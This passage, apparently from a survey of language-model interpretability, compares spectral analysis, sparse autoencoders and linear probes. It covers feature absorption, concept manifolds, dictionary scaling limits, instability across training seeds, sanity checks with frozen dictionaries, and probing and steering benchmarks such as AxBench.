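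These benefits take a lot of computation, because a crosscoder needs a separate encoder and decoder for every checkpoint. The largest crosscoder Ge and colleagues fitted to the 160-million-parameter model has about 4.8 billion parameters, 30 times as many as the model. Bayazit and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor to compare three checkpoints of a billion-parameter model, and they expect difficulties comparing many checkpoints of models with more than 7 billion parameters.

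The results therefore come mostly from small models and simple tasks. Ge and colleagues attribute the simple tasks to the limited abilities of the Pythia models, the quality of the dictionaries, and the methods for tracing features to behaviour. Bayazit and colleagues add that the choice of checkpoints can influence the conclusions and that grammar benchmarks cover only part of real language.

Labelling is also subjective. In the study by Bayazit and colleagues, the annotators did not see when a feature mattered, so they could not adjust its label to fit the expected trend. Native speakers checked the labels for languages that none of the annotators spoke natively. These precautions reduce bias, but a model may use concepts that people have no words for.

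A shortage of checkpoints also limits this work. Ge and colleagues could not look for the turning point in BLOOM and OLMo because these models have too few checkpoints from the beginning of training. Xu and colleagues list several prominent open models, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3, whose developers released no intermediate checkpoints.

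## Whether a concept is an axis, a dictionary feature or a boundary

A concept is an axis in spectral analysis, a feature in a sparse dictionary, and a boundary between two groups of labelled examples in linear probing. Running all three methods on the same vectors can therefore produce three different lists of concepts.

### Four words and three definitions

As an invented example, suppose that "The organism that can move is" leads to "dog" or "shark", and "The organism that grows roots is" leads to "tulip" or "oak". Each word also has a context that leads only to it: "barks" for "dog", "has gills" for "shark", "grows from a bulb" for "tulip" and "drops acorns" for "oak".

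The centred support matrix for these six contexts has three singular dimensions, with singular values of 1.73, 1 and 1. The four single-word contexts contribute equally to every way of contrasting the words. The two shared contexts add weight only to the contrast between animals and plants, which therefore comes first. Multiplying each word's scores by the square roots of the singular values gives its vector. The last two columns show the second and third coordinates after a 45-degree rotation of their axes:

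| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Dimension 2, rotated | Dimension 3, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.658 | 0.707 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| shark | 0.658 | −0.707 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| tulip | −0.658 | 0 | 0.707 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| oak | −0.658 | 0 | −0.707 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the rotation, the second dimension separates "dog" from "shark" and the third separates "tulip" from "oak". After it, the second dimension puts "dog" and "tulip" on one side and "shark" and "oak" on the other, a grouping with no obvious meaning. Because the two singular values are equal, both sets of axes give valid decompositions of the table. The rotation doesn't change the plane that the two axes span or the distances between words, so "dog" is still 1.41 from "shark" and 1.65 from "tulip".

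Ties like this also occur in the theory of common and rare classes. With more than two classes of each kind, Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that all the distinctions among common classes share one singular value, and all those among rare classes share another. To write down the singular vectors, they had to pick a set of axes for each group.

Exact ties are unlikely in ordinary text, but breaking a tie doesn't guarantee a meaningful axis. If we add a seventh context to the example, "The emblem on the flag is a", followed by "dog" and "tulip", the singular values become 1.73, 1.41 and 1. The second axis is then exactly "dog" and "tulip" against "shark" and "oak", a grouping that comes from a single coincidence in the text.

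A linear probe can also pick out the meaningless grouping. The sum of a word's original second and third coordinates is 0.707 for "dog" and "tulip" and −0.707 for the other two, so a boundary at zero separates the pairs. A linear probe can fit any labelling of these four points, and in d dimensions it can fit any labelling of d + 1 points, provided they don't all lie in a flat space of fewer dimensions. Hidden states often have thousands of dimensions, so perfect accuracy on a few thousand training examples means little. This is one reason for using control tasks.

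Testing on held-out words does distinguish the two groupings. When a probe that leaves the widest possible gap between the groups is trained on any three of the words, it classifies the fourth correctly for animals against plants and incorrectly for the meaningless grouping. So a boundary is better evidence of a concept when it also works for words the probe has not seen.

The best sparse dictionary here has one feature per word and none for "animal", even though "animal" is the leading axis of the spectral analysis and easy for a probe to find. Suppose every feature direction has length 1. One way to represent "dog" is with a shared "animal" feature at 0.658 and a feature for the particular word at 0.707, for a total activation of 1.365. Another is with a single feature pointing straight at "dog", whose activation is the length of the vector, 0.966. Both reconstruct the vector exactly, but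 the second has a 29% lower sparsity penalty, for the same reason that walking diagonally across a field is shorter than walking along two sides.

### Splitting and absorption

In extreme cases of feature splitting, several specific features replace a general one. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary with separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. In a related problem, feature absorption, the general feature remains but unexpectedly fails to activate on some examples. A feature for female names might be inactive on "Lily" because another feature represents that name specifically.

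*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed how absorption arises, using vectors built from four perpendicular directions. One direction was present 25% of the time and the other three 5% of the time each. When the directions occurred independently, a sparse autoencoder with four features recovered all of them. Spectral analysis could not have done so, because the three rarer directions have the same variance and any rotation of the axes among them would fit equally well. Sparsity singles out the true directions because only they allow so few features to be active at once.

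Chanin and colleagues then made one change, so that the second direction occurred only when the first did, as "dog" occurs only where "animal" applies. The autoencoder's first feature stopped activating whenever the second direction was present, and its second feature pointed along the sum of the two directions. The reconstruction was still perfect. With directions of length 1, two separate features at strength 1 have a total sparsity penalty of 2, while one feature along the diagonal has a penalty of 1.41. At these frequencies, the average penalty for the pair falls from 0.30 to 0.27.

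In the four-word example, "animal" never occurs without a particular animal, so a separate general feature is unnecessary. In the experiment, the first direction often occurred without the second, so its feature remained but did not fire when both were present.

Chanin and colleagues looked for the same thing in Gemma 2, Google's two-billion-parameter language model, using published autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. They chose a concept with an indisputable answer, the first letter of a word. One feature seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a feature for the word "short" was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had about a fifth of the main feature's alignment with a linear probe for "starts with S", but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of the "S" direction.

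They then tested whether the model relied on this contribution. Removing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, and no other feature had a comparable effect. When they first deleted the probe's direction from the "short" feature, removing the feature had little effect. The model therefore used the direction that the probe had found, which the dictionary had unexpectedly placed in the "short" feature. The evidence is strong, but it covers only one word and one dictionary.

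Chanin and colleagues also measured how common absorption is. They counted a word if a probe classified it correctly, the main features for the letter missed it, and a single other feature aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect on spelling. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including some for Llama and Qwen models, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The average rate reached about 35% in some of them, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The exact rates are uncertain because Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting examples, and nobody has estimated how many false positives the method produces. They also think it misses cases in which absorption is spread across several features. The method fails in later layers, where the model has moved the information about the letter to another position in the text.

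The measurement uses the probe's definition of a concept as the standard. This is reasonable for spelling, because "short" does start with S. It would be less clearly reasonable for a concept such as "formal tone", where a feature that leaves out some labelled examples might match the model's own distinction better than the labels do.

Splitting is not always a mistake either. One of the dictionaries had separate features for words starting with a capital L and a small l, which a researcher can easily recognise and combine. But a split doesn't prove that the model makes the finer distinction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from only two round clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 random features had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two. The features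 of a large dictionary can therefore be much finer than anything in the data.

Dictionaries that are too small have the opposite problem, known as hedging. An autoencoder with fewer features than the data contain can lower its reconstruction error by merging features that tend to occur together. But the language model can also merge correlated features, and then the merged feature describes it correctly.

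Features can also be combinations of other features. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. Its dictionary had only 2,304 entries, with about four active for each direction, and accounted for 55% of the variance in those directions. A similar, earlier analysis split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The sparsity penalty favours such combinations for the same reason it favours "dog" over "animal" plus a word feature. These analyses covered only the directions, so they do not show whether the model uses the combination or its parts.

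### Concepts that lie on curves

The concepts discussed so far are either present or absent, or vary in degree. Days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, don't fit this pattern. The circle lies in a plane, but no single direction represents the day.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied such shapes in the 19th layer of Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

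They call them manifolds, a mathematical term for smooth curves and surfaces, and admit the name is "partly convention" and "partly hope". Days of the week formed a cycle, and temperatures and ages varied smoothly along curves. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, arranged by hue and lightness.

These shapes also affect what the model does. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved a hidden state from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

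A sparse autoencoder can represent a curve in two ways. In global capture, a small, fixed group of features spans the flat space that contains the curve, and their activations give each point's coordinates in that space. In local tiling, each feature is active on one stretch of the curve.

The penalty that removed "animal" also favours tiling. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, four features pointing right, left, up and down can represent every day, with at most two active at once and an average total activation of 1.27. With seven features, one per day, the total is only 1. If the dictionary has enough room, a list of separate days therefore has the lower penalty, although that list doesn't show that Monday comes after Sunday.

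Bhalla and colleagues proved that global capture is possible if the reconstruction is accurate, a group of features spans exactly the right space, and the overlaps between feature directions are small. For a space of k dimensions, the largest overlap must be below 1/(2k − 1), which is one third for a circle. The proof assumes an ideal method of choosing the active features, which a trained encoder only approximates.

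Bhalla and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data containing 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. Global capture worked best when about four features were active at a time. With fewer, the shapes were split across unrelated groups of features, while with more, many redundant features were active at each point, which they call dilution.

They then trained five types of autoencoder on Llama's hidden states. For each concept, they selected the most useful features one by one and measured how much of the shape the selection could reconstruct. The reconstructions kept improving well beyond the number of features that global capture would need, so the autoencoders had diluted the shapes. For calendar years, some features were active on years with the same last digit, and others carried information about the decade. These features have sensible labels, but none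 shows that years form a continuous sequence.

Strengthening a single feature that covers a small stretch of a curve may push the hidden state off the curve instead of along it, so Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover whole curves by grouping features. They fitted an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of features tends to be active together or to exclude each other, after accounting for the other features. Features that jointly span a curve should be active together, while those that each cover a different stretch of it should exclude one another.

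This method grouped features for colours, days and temperatures much better than comparing the features' directions did, though the comparison used only three features for each concept. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, related to measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues regard such grouping as a workaround until better autoencoders exist.

Linear probes have a different difficulty with curves. In the plane of the circle, a straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days because they are neighbours, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. Two probes that predict horizontal and vertical position would together recover the whole circle, but a researcher has to suspect a circle before choosing those labels. Spectral analysis finds the plane without labels but doesn't determine the axes within it.

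### How a curve could use up a dictionary

If tiling always lowers the loss, a larger dictionary might describe the same few curves in ever finer detail instead of finding new concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled this as a problem of allocation. Each concept i occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ dictionary features, which leave a loss of Lᵢ(nᵢ) whenever it occurs. Training then amounts to dividing N features among the concepts so as to minimise:

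Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

One feature is enough for a concept that is either present or absent, so a dictionary of N features finds the N most common such concepts. But for a concept represented as a curve, the loss may keep falling slightly with each extra feature. If the curve is common enough, another feature for it can reduce the total loss more than a first feature for a rare concept would.

Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on each curve is proportional to n^(−β). If β is larger than α, the loss on a curve soon becomes too small to matter, and the number of concepts found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, for example, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about seven times as many concepts.

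A single curved concept can greatly reduce the number of concepts a dictionary finds. In one simulation, the most common concept was a curve whose loss fell slowly as more features were assigned to it, and every other concept was either present or absent. A dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts, because nearly all its other features went to the curve.

Whether this happens in real models is unknown. Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points on a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly until dozens of features tiled the circle. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders did not tile the shape, and extra features soon stopped reducing the loss. Real hidden states may well vary in this way. The model also assumes that different concepts occupy perpendicular spaces and that each feature serves only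 one concept. Absorption contradicts the second assumption. The results from Llama show that autoencoders spread curves over more features than necessary, but not that this prevents them from finding rarer concepts.

### How many concepts a linear method can read

Another limit applies even to concepts that are plain directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that the linear representation hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that the hidden state h is a sum of directions aᵢ, each multiplied by the strength zᵢ of its feature. The second is that a linear probe bᵢ can read each strength back:

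h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …

zᵢ ≈ bᵢ · h

The direction that stores a feature can differ from the direction that reads it. In the earlier example of overlapping features, with plural along (1, 0) and animal along (0.6, 0.8), projecting the purely animal hidden state (1.2, 1.6) onto the plural direction gave a false plural reading of 1.2. If the model stores only these two features, the probe (1, −0.75) gives 0 for that state, because it is perpendicular to the animal direction, and still gives 1 for a plural of strength 1. A probe therefore has to exclude the other features' contributions, which may require a direction different from the one that stores its own feature.

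Garg and colleagues proved that a model could store all its features in nearly the same direction and still make them readable, using probes almost perpendicular to the features they read. This requires long vectors and is impossible if all storage and probe vectors have length 1. In general, though, a probe's weights show how to read a concept, but not necessarily which direction the model would have to add to express it. The same distinction applies to the encoder and decoder of a sparse autoencoder.

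They then asked how many dimensions d a model needs to store m features when at most k are active at once. If the reader can use any method, classical results show that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. If every feature must be linearly readable for every possible combination, the requirement lies between two bounds:

(k²/log k) · log(m/k) ≲ d ≲ k² log m

The symbol ≲ leaves out constants that depend on the permitted error. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so linear reading is compatible with superposition. However, linear reading allows fewer features to be active together. Doubling k roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed for an unrestricted reader but nearly quadruples it for a linear one.

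The square comes from the worst case. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. If k features are active and all their overlaps push a reading the same way, the error is about k/√d, so keeping it small requires d to grow with k². The lower bound shows that no choice of directions and probes can avoid nearly quadratic growth. Adding a threshold or a ReLU to the probe, or asking only whether a feature is present, doesn't help much, so the limit also applies to the one-step encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder.

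The worst case may be too pessimistic for ordinary text. If the overlaps have random signs, they partly cancel, and the error grows only with √k. Vompa (2026) proved in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that about k log m dimensions are enough in this case to read any given combination of features with high probability.

The difference is large in practice. With 100,000 features, 20 active at once, a permitted error of 0.5, a 1% chance of failure and no noise, the random construction by Garg and colleagues needs about 88,000 dimensions to guarantee every combination. Vompa's formula gives about 2,700 dimensions for a given combination, which is within the range of current language models.

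The more favourable result assumes that the directions are random and unrelated to which features occur together. In a real model, related features such as "Christmas" and "December" may have similar directions. This similarity helps when the features occur together, but it could cause errors in an unusual phrase such as "Christmas in July". Vompa also notes that a transformer can in principle decode its hidden states in several steps, correcting for interference as it goes. Such a model could use features that neither a linear probe nor a standard sparse autoencoder can read reliably.

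### Where each definition fails

The four words can be divided into two groups in seven ways. Spectral analysis yields three axes for them, the best dictionary has four features, and a probe can find a boundary for each of the seven divisions. Each number depends on a different assumption about which distinctions count as concepts, so none of them is the number of concepts in the data.

Spectral analysis assumes that each concept is an axis that is perpendicular to the others and accounts for a large share of the table. This works for a broad distinction whose weight is distinct from the others, such as animals versus plants. It fails when several distinctions have similar weights, when a coincidence in the text outweighs a meaningful distinction, or when there are more concepts than dimensions. When weights are similar, the space that their axes span is more reliable than any single axis.

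Sparse dictionary learning assumes that a concept is a single direction, present in few inputs and largely independent of other concepts. When this holds, it can recover directions that spectral analysis leaves undetermined. But many human concepts form hierarchies or continuous ranges, and for these the dictionary with the lowest training loss often consists of features for special cases. A group of features may then correspond to a concept even if no single feature does.

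Probing defines a concept as a distinction that a person chose in advance and that a flat boundary can reproduce. Probes are therefore the most reliable of the three methods for a general concept such as "starts with S", which a dictionary may split across many features. However, a successful probe cannot show that the model itself makes that distinction, and a probe may fail only because the model represents the concept in a form that a flat boundary cannot separate.

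## How the methods fare against repeated runs and simple baselines

If a concept belongs to the model rather than the method, it should turn up again when a researcher repeats the analysis. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights gives the same result on every full run with the same labelled hidden states, because its loss has a single minimum. A singular value decomposition also gives the same result, apart from the signs of its dimensions and the rotation of those with equal singular values. But a sparse autoencoder starts from random values and its loss has many local minima, so two runs can end with different dictionaries.

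### Same data, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the dictionaries differ. They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the output of one layer component of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Both autoencoders saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting values.

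Because features are numbered arbitrarily, Paulo and Belrose used a standard algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Such a match is very unlikely to arise by chance, since in a space of 768 dimensions, like Pythia's, the best of 32,768 random directions would typically reach a similarity of only about 0.15.

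The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more autoencoders on the Pythia model reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features, as did dictionaries with more features active at once. Longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders with ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped with each other more than TopK autoencoders did, even at the same level of sparsity.

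Many of the unmatched features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature it was paired with in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and was active on short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder could easily have missed the legal feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

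### The span is more stable than the features

A feature may have no match in a second dictionary because that dictionary missed something, or because it describes the same part of the space with different directions. To distinguish these cases, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. For every feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

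On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures look better than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the dictionaries were smaller, the model was different, and only the decoder directions had to match.

Unstable features were active less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. They also tended to respond to the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues then removed random sets of either unstable or stable features, making the unstable sets four times as large to make up for their lower activity. Removing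 the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

An experiment with artificial data suggests why some features don't reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues built vectors in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, of which 80 were spread through the whole space and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but a feature for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The plane was easier to recover than the directions within it. Features for a smooth range of meanings, such as temperatures along a curve, could also differ between runs, because an autoencoder can divide the curve at different points.

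GPT-2 showed signs of the same pattern. The leading singular directions of the unstable features in one dictionary also accounted well for the unstable features in the others. The effective number of dimensions of these features was around 60% of the total. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of a typical vector's squared length, so the agreement among the leading directions is better evidence than the overlap of the whole span. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

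They also found ways to reduce this instability. With ReLU and a sparsity penalty, fewer than 1% of features were unstable, but the reconstructions were worse. One JumpReLU autoencoder reconstructed GPT-2's hidden states as well as the best TopK one, with about a third as many unstable features (3.8% against 11.8%). Another method is to pool the features from several runs, keep those most likely to reappear, and briefly train the resulting dictionary. This gave nearly the usual reconstruction quality with far fewer unstable features, but it requires training several autoencoders first.

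### More data is only a partial cure

In the main GPT-2 setting, the share of unstable features fell early in the autoencoders' training and then levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of data more closely in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million hidden states from each of three language models with ones trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature.

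For the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the proportion of shared features rose from 2% to 17% to 29% with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the average number of active features across a batch. With ReLU it rose from 28% to 41% to 47%. But reconstruction quality was already close to its final level at 25 million, and scores for automatic descriptions sometimes fell as the amount of data increased. An autoencoder can therefore do well on the usual tests long before its features stabilize.

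This design does not show how closely two runs with 500 million hidden states would agree, and it may overstate the agreement. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random values. If the runs shared their starting values, independent runs would probably agree less.

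Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, under four conditions, an autoencoder trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it as the amount of data increases. One condition is that every dictionary with the lowest possible loss contains the same features. If several dictionaries fit equally well, as may happen when many features lie in one plane, more data will not determine which one an autoencoder learns.

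### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested in two ways whether a dictionary that had learned little could still score well. If it could, good scores would be less convincing.

The first test used artificial vectors with 100 dimensions, built from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. When all directions were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance in the vectors. When some directions were much more common than others, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. They mainly recovered the most common directions, so low reconstruction error does not show that a dictionary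 has found the rare ones.

Second, they trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 while keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. One version had a frozen decoder, so its feature directions stayed random and only the encoder was trained. Another had a decoder whose directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The third had frozen encoder directions, which largely determine when each feature is active, but its thresholds and decoder were trained.

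The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 features, fitted to one layer of Gemma 2. The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the one or five features most relevant to a concept. The editing test replaces some of the feature activations for one word with those for another. A successful edit might change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French.

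| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Automatic descriptions were almost as accurate for the nearly frozen version (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90). Across the two models, the fully trained versions were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at one-feature probing in 21 and at editing in 20, so Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines match trained autoencoders is too strong. But the probing and description scores differ so little that a good score alone is weak evidence of what an autoencoder has learned. With tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept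 by chance.

The nearly frozen decoder can also learn a good deal, although its directions cannot align fully with new ones. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction perpendicular to that starting value. Two random directions in Gemma 2's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02. Both versions with restricted decoders are also free to learn when to activate each feature.

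Korznikov and colleagues report that fully trained autoencoders were only 3 to 8% better than the best frozen ones at probing with five features. They use this result to answer the possible defence that autoencoders learn useful groups of features even if the individual features mean little. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders rather than a verdict against the method.

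Repeated runs can reveal a problem that these scores don't detect. Two frozen decoders with different random seeds will have almost no directions in common, however well each scores. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 model with random weights. The features received convincing automatic descriptions, as Thomas Heap and colleagues had found for untrained transformers in 2025, but hardly any reappeared across seeds. With the trained GPT-2, a large set of features did reappear.

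Dictionary features from an untrained model can have plausible descriptions because a feature that responds to a single token is easy to describe, and a model needs no training to tell tokens apart. An untrained model is therefore as useful a baseline for dictionaries as it is for probes.

### Finding concepts that a person has chosen

Another test is whether a dictionary makes a known concept easier to detect. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They took the last token's hidden state from one layer of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For the autoencoder-based probes, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The baselines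 applied logistic regression or one of four other standard methods directly to the hidden state.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. To imitate a practitioner's choice, they used validation data to pick the best method for each task, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines plus the autoencoder-based probes. When data was plentiful and balanced, they picked an autoencoder-based probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

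This was not surprising, because a dictionary's activations cannot contain more information about a concept than the hidden state they come from. Kantamneni and colleagues expected dictionaries to help more when learning was difficult, since a few meaningful features should be easier to learn from than thousands of raw numbers. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and switched up to half of the labels. The dictionary-based probes had no advantage on average under any of these conditions. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as text in another language, ordinary logistic regression usually generalised better.

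Some early successes disappeared when the baselines improved. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the study's two lead researchers, Subhash and Josh, describes combining each feature's activations across a whole text instead of using only the last token. This raised the share of tasks on which the dictionary won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% against a baseline that also combined information across tokens. Features also revealed mistakes in a dataset of grammatical sentences and an accidental clue in another dataset, where AI-written texts ended with a full stop more often than human ones. Logistic regression could reveal the same problems, but the features made them easier to notice.

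A commenter on the post objected that even a perfect dictionary might do worse than ordinary probes in this comparison. The main comparison used a single layer for every task, and the model may not represent a given concept as a direction there. A concept may also consist of more features than the dictionary-based probe can use. In both cases, an ordinary probe can still succeed by combining many weak signals. The objection is a good reason not to treat the result as a measure of how faithfully a dictionary describes the model, but someone who already has labels should still start with an ordinary probe.

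### AxBench and the reply to it

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model, which means changing its hidden states so that a concept appears in its output. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers, with two layers from each of two Gemma 2 models. They took the concepts from automatic labels for features in published dictionaries. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, including difficult negative examples that used a related word in a different sense.

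For steering, a language model gave each answer scores from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any of them is low. The table gives averages over the four layers for some of the methods:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
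| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Dictionary feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without hidden states | 0.914 | not tested |
| Dictionary feature chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

Most of the dictionary's problem with detection came from its automatic labels. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature instead, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that the automatic labels often describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. The remaining differences are hard to interpret because the vocabulary of the test texts was often enough to identify the concept. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.914.

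Better detection did not lead to better steering. The linear probe detected concepts very well but steered worse than a dictionary feature. This fits the earlier point that the direction a probe uses to detect a concept can differ from the direction that expresses it. Choosing a dictionary feature for its detection score did not improve steering either.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated dictionaries because of how it chose and labelled features. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts by topic. For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and tested how well this share predicted each tag. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, removed features that seemed unlikely to influence the output, and selected the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They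 then tuned the steering strength separately for each pair.

On several Stack Exchange sites, steering with these features was about as effective as LoRA had been in AxBench, but still less effective than prompting. Leaving out the check for influence on the output made little difference, so a feature that matched a tag well usually also steered the model towards that topic. Successful steering is better evidence than a detection score that the model uses the features.

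Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA scores from AxBench, which used different concepts, so the comparison with LoRA is not direct. Their own concepts were the best matches among fairly common topics. Prompting also scored higher on these concepts than on those in AxBench, possibly because simpler labels are easier for a model to follow. The reply shows that well-chosen features can steer effectively, but not that a typical feature can, and it does not change the detection results.

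### The case for judging dictionaries by discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) say in *Position* that the negative results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give autoencoder research a lower priority. They argue that those results concern the wrong kind of task, because in detection and steering the researcher specifies the concept at the start. They think dictionaries are most useful when the researcher is looking for unknown concepts.

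In one example, the researchers started with news headlines and a measure of how much attention each received. They trained an autoencoder on vectors for the headlines, selected the features that predicted attention, and turned the features' descriptions into hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, prompting a language model and other methods did, and people rated the hypotheses as more helpful.

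Another example concerns how a model writes a rhyming couplet. Researchers at Anthropic found two features that were active immediately after a first line ending in "grab it". One was for words that rhyme with "it", and the other was for "rabbit", the word that would end the second line. Intervention experiments confirmed that the model was planning the rhyme. A researcher with a probe could have tested for "rabbit" at that position, but would have needed a reason to look for it there.

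Unreliable features are also less of a problem in discovery. Once a researcher has used a feature to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests attract attention, they can label the headlines for protest directly and test the hypothesis without the autoencoder. The test is still valid if the feature missed some of these headlines. In detection and steering, the same mistakes would reduce performance.

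This is a convincing answer to the 113-task study and the detection half of AxBench, but a less convincing one to the other two lines of criticism. The work on seeds shows that one run can miss many interpretable features, which matters if the aim is to find something nobody has thought of. The comparisons that Peng and colleagues describe also don't include a dictionary with frozen parts. Such a dictionary might suggest useful hypotheses too, since its features received good descriptions in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues. Peng and colleagues accept that some researchers will consider tasks with known concepts more important, and that dictionaries may yet prove useful for those tasks too.

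### Which claims about emergence depend on the run

The studies of training histories in earlier sections rely on autoencoders or crosscoders. None of the seed comparisons described here used crosscoders, and Korznikov and colleagues did not test frozen versions of them, so nobody knows how well the figures apply to crosscoders. They probably have the same general problem, because they also start from random values and have many possible solutions.

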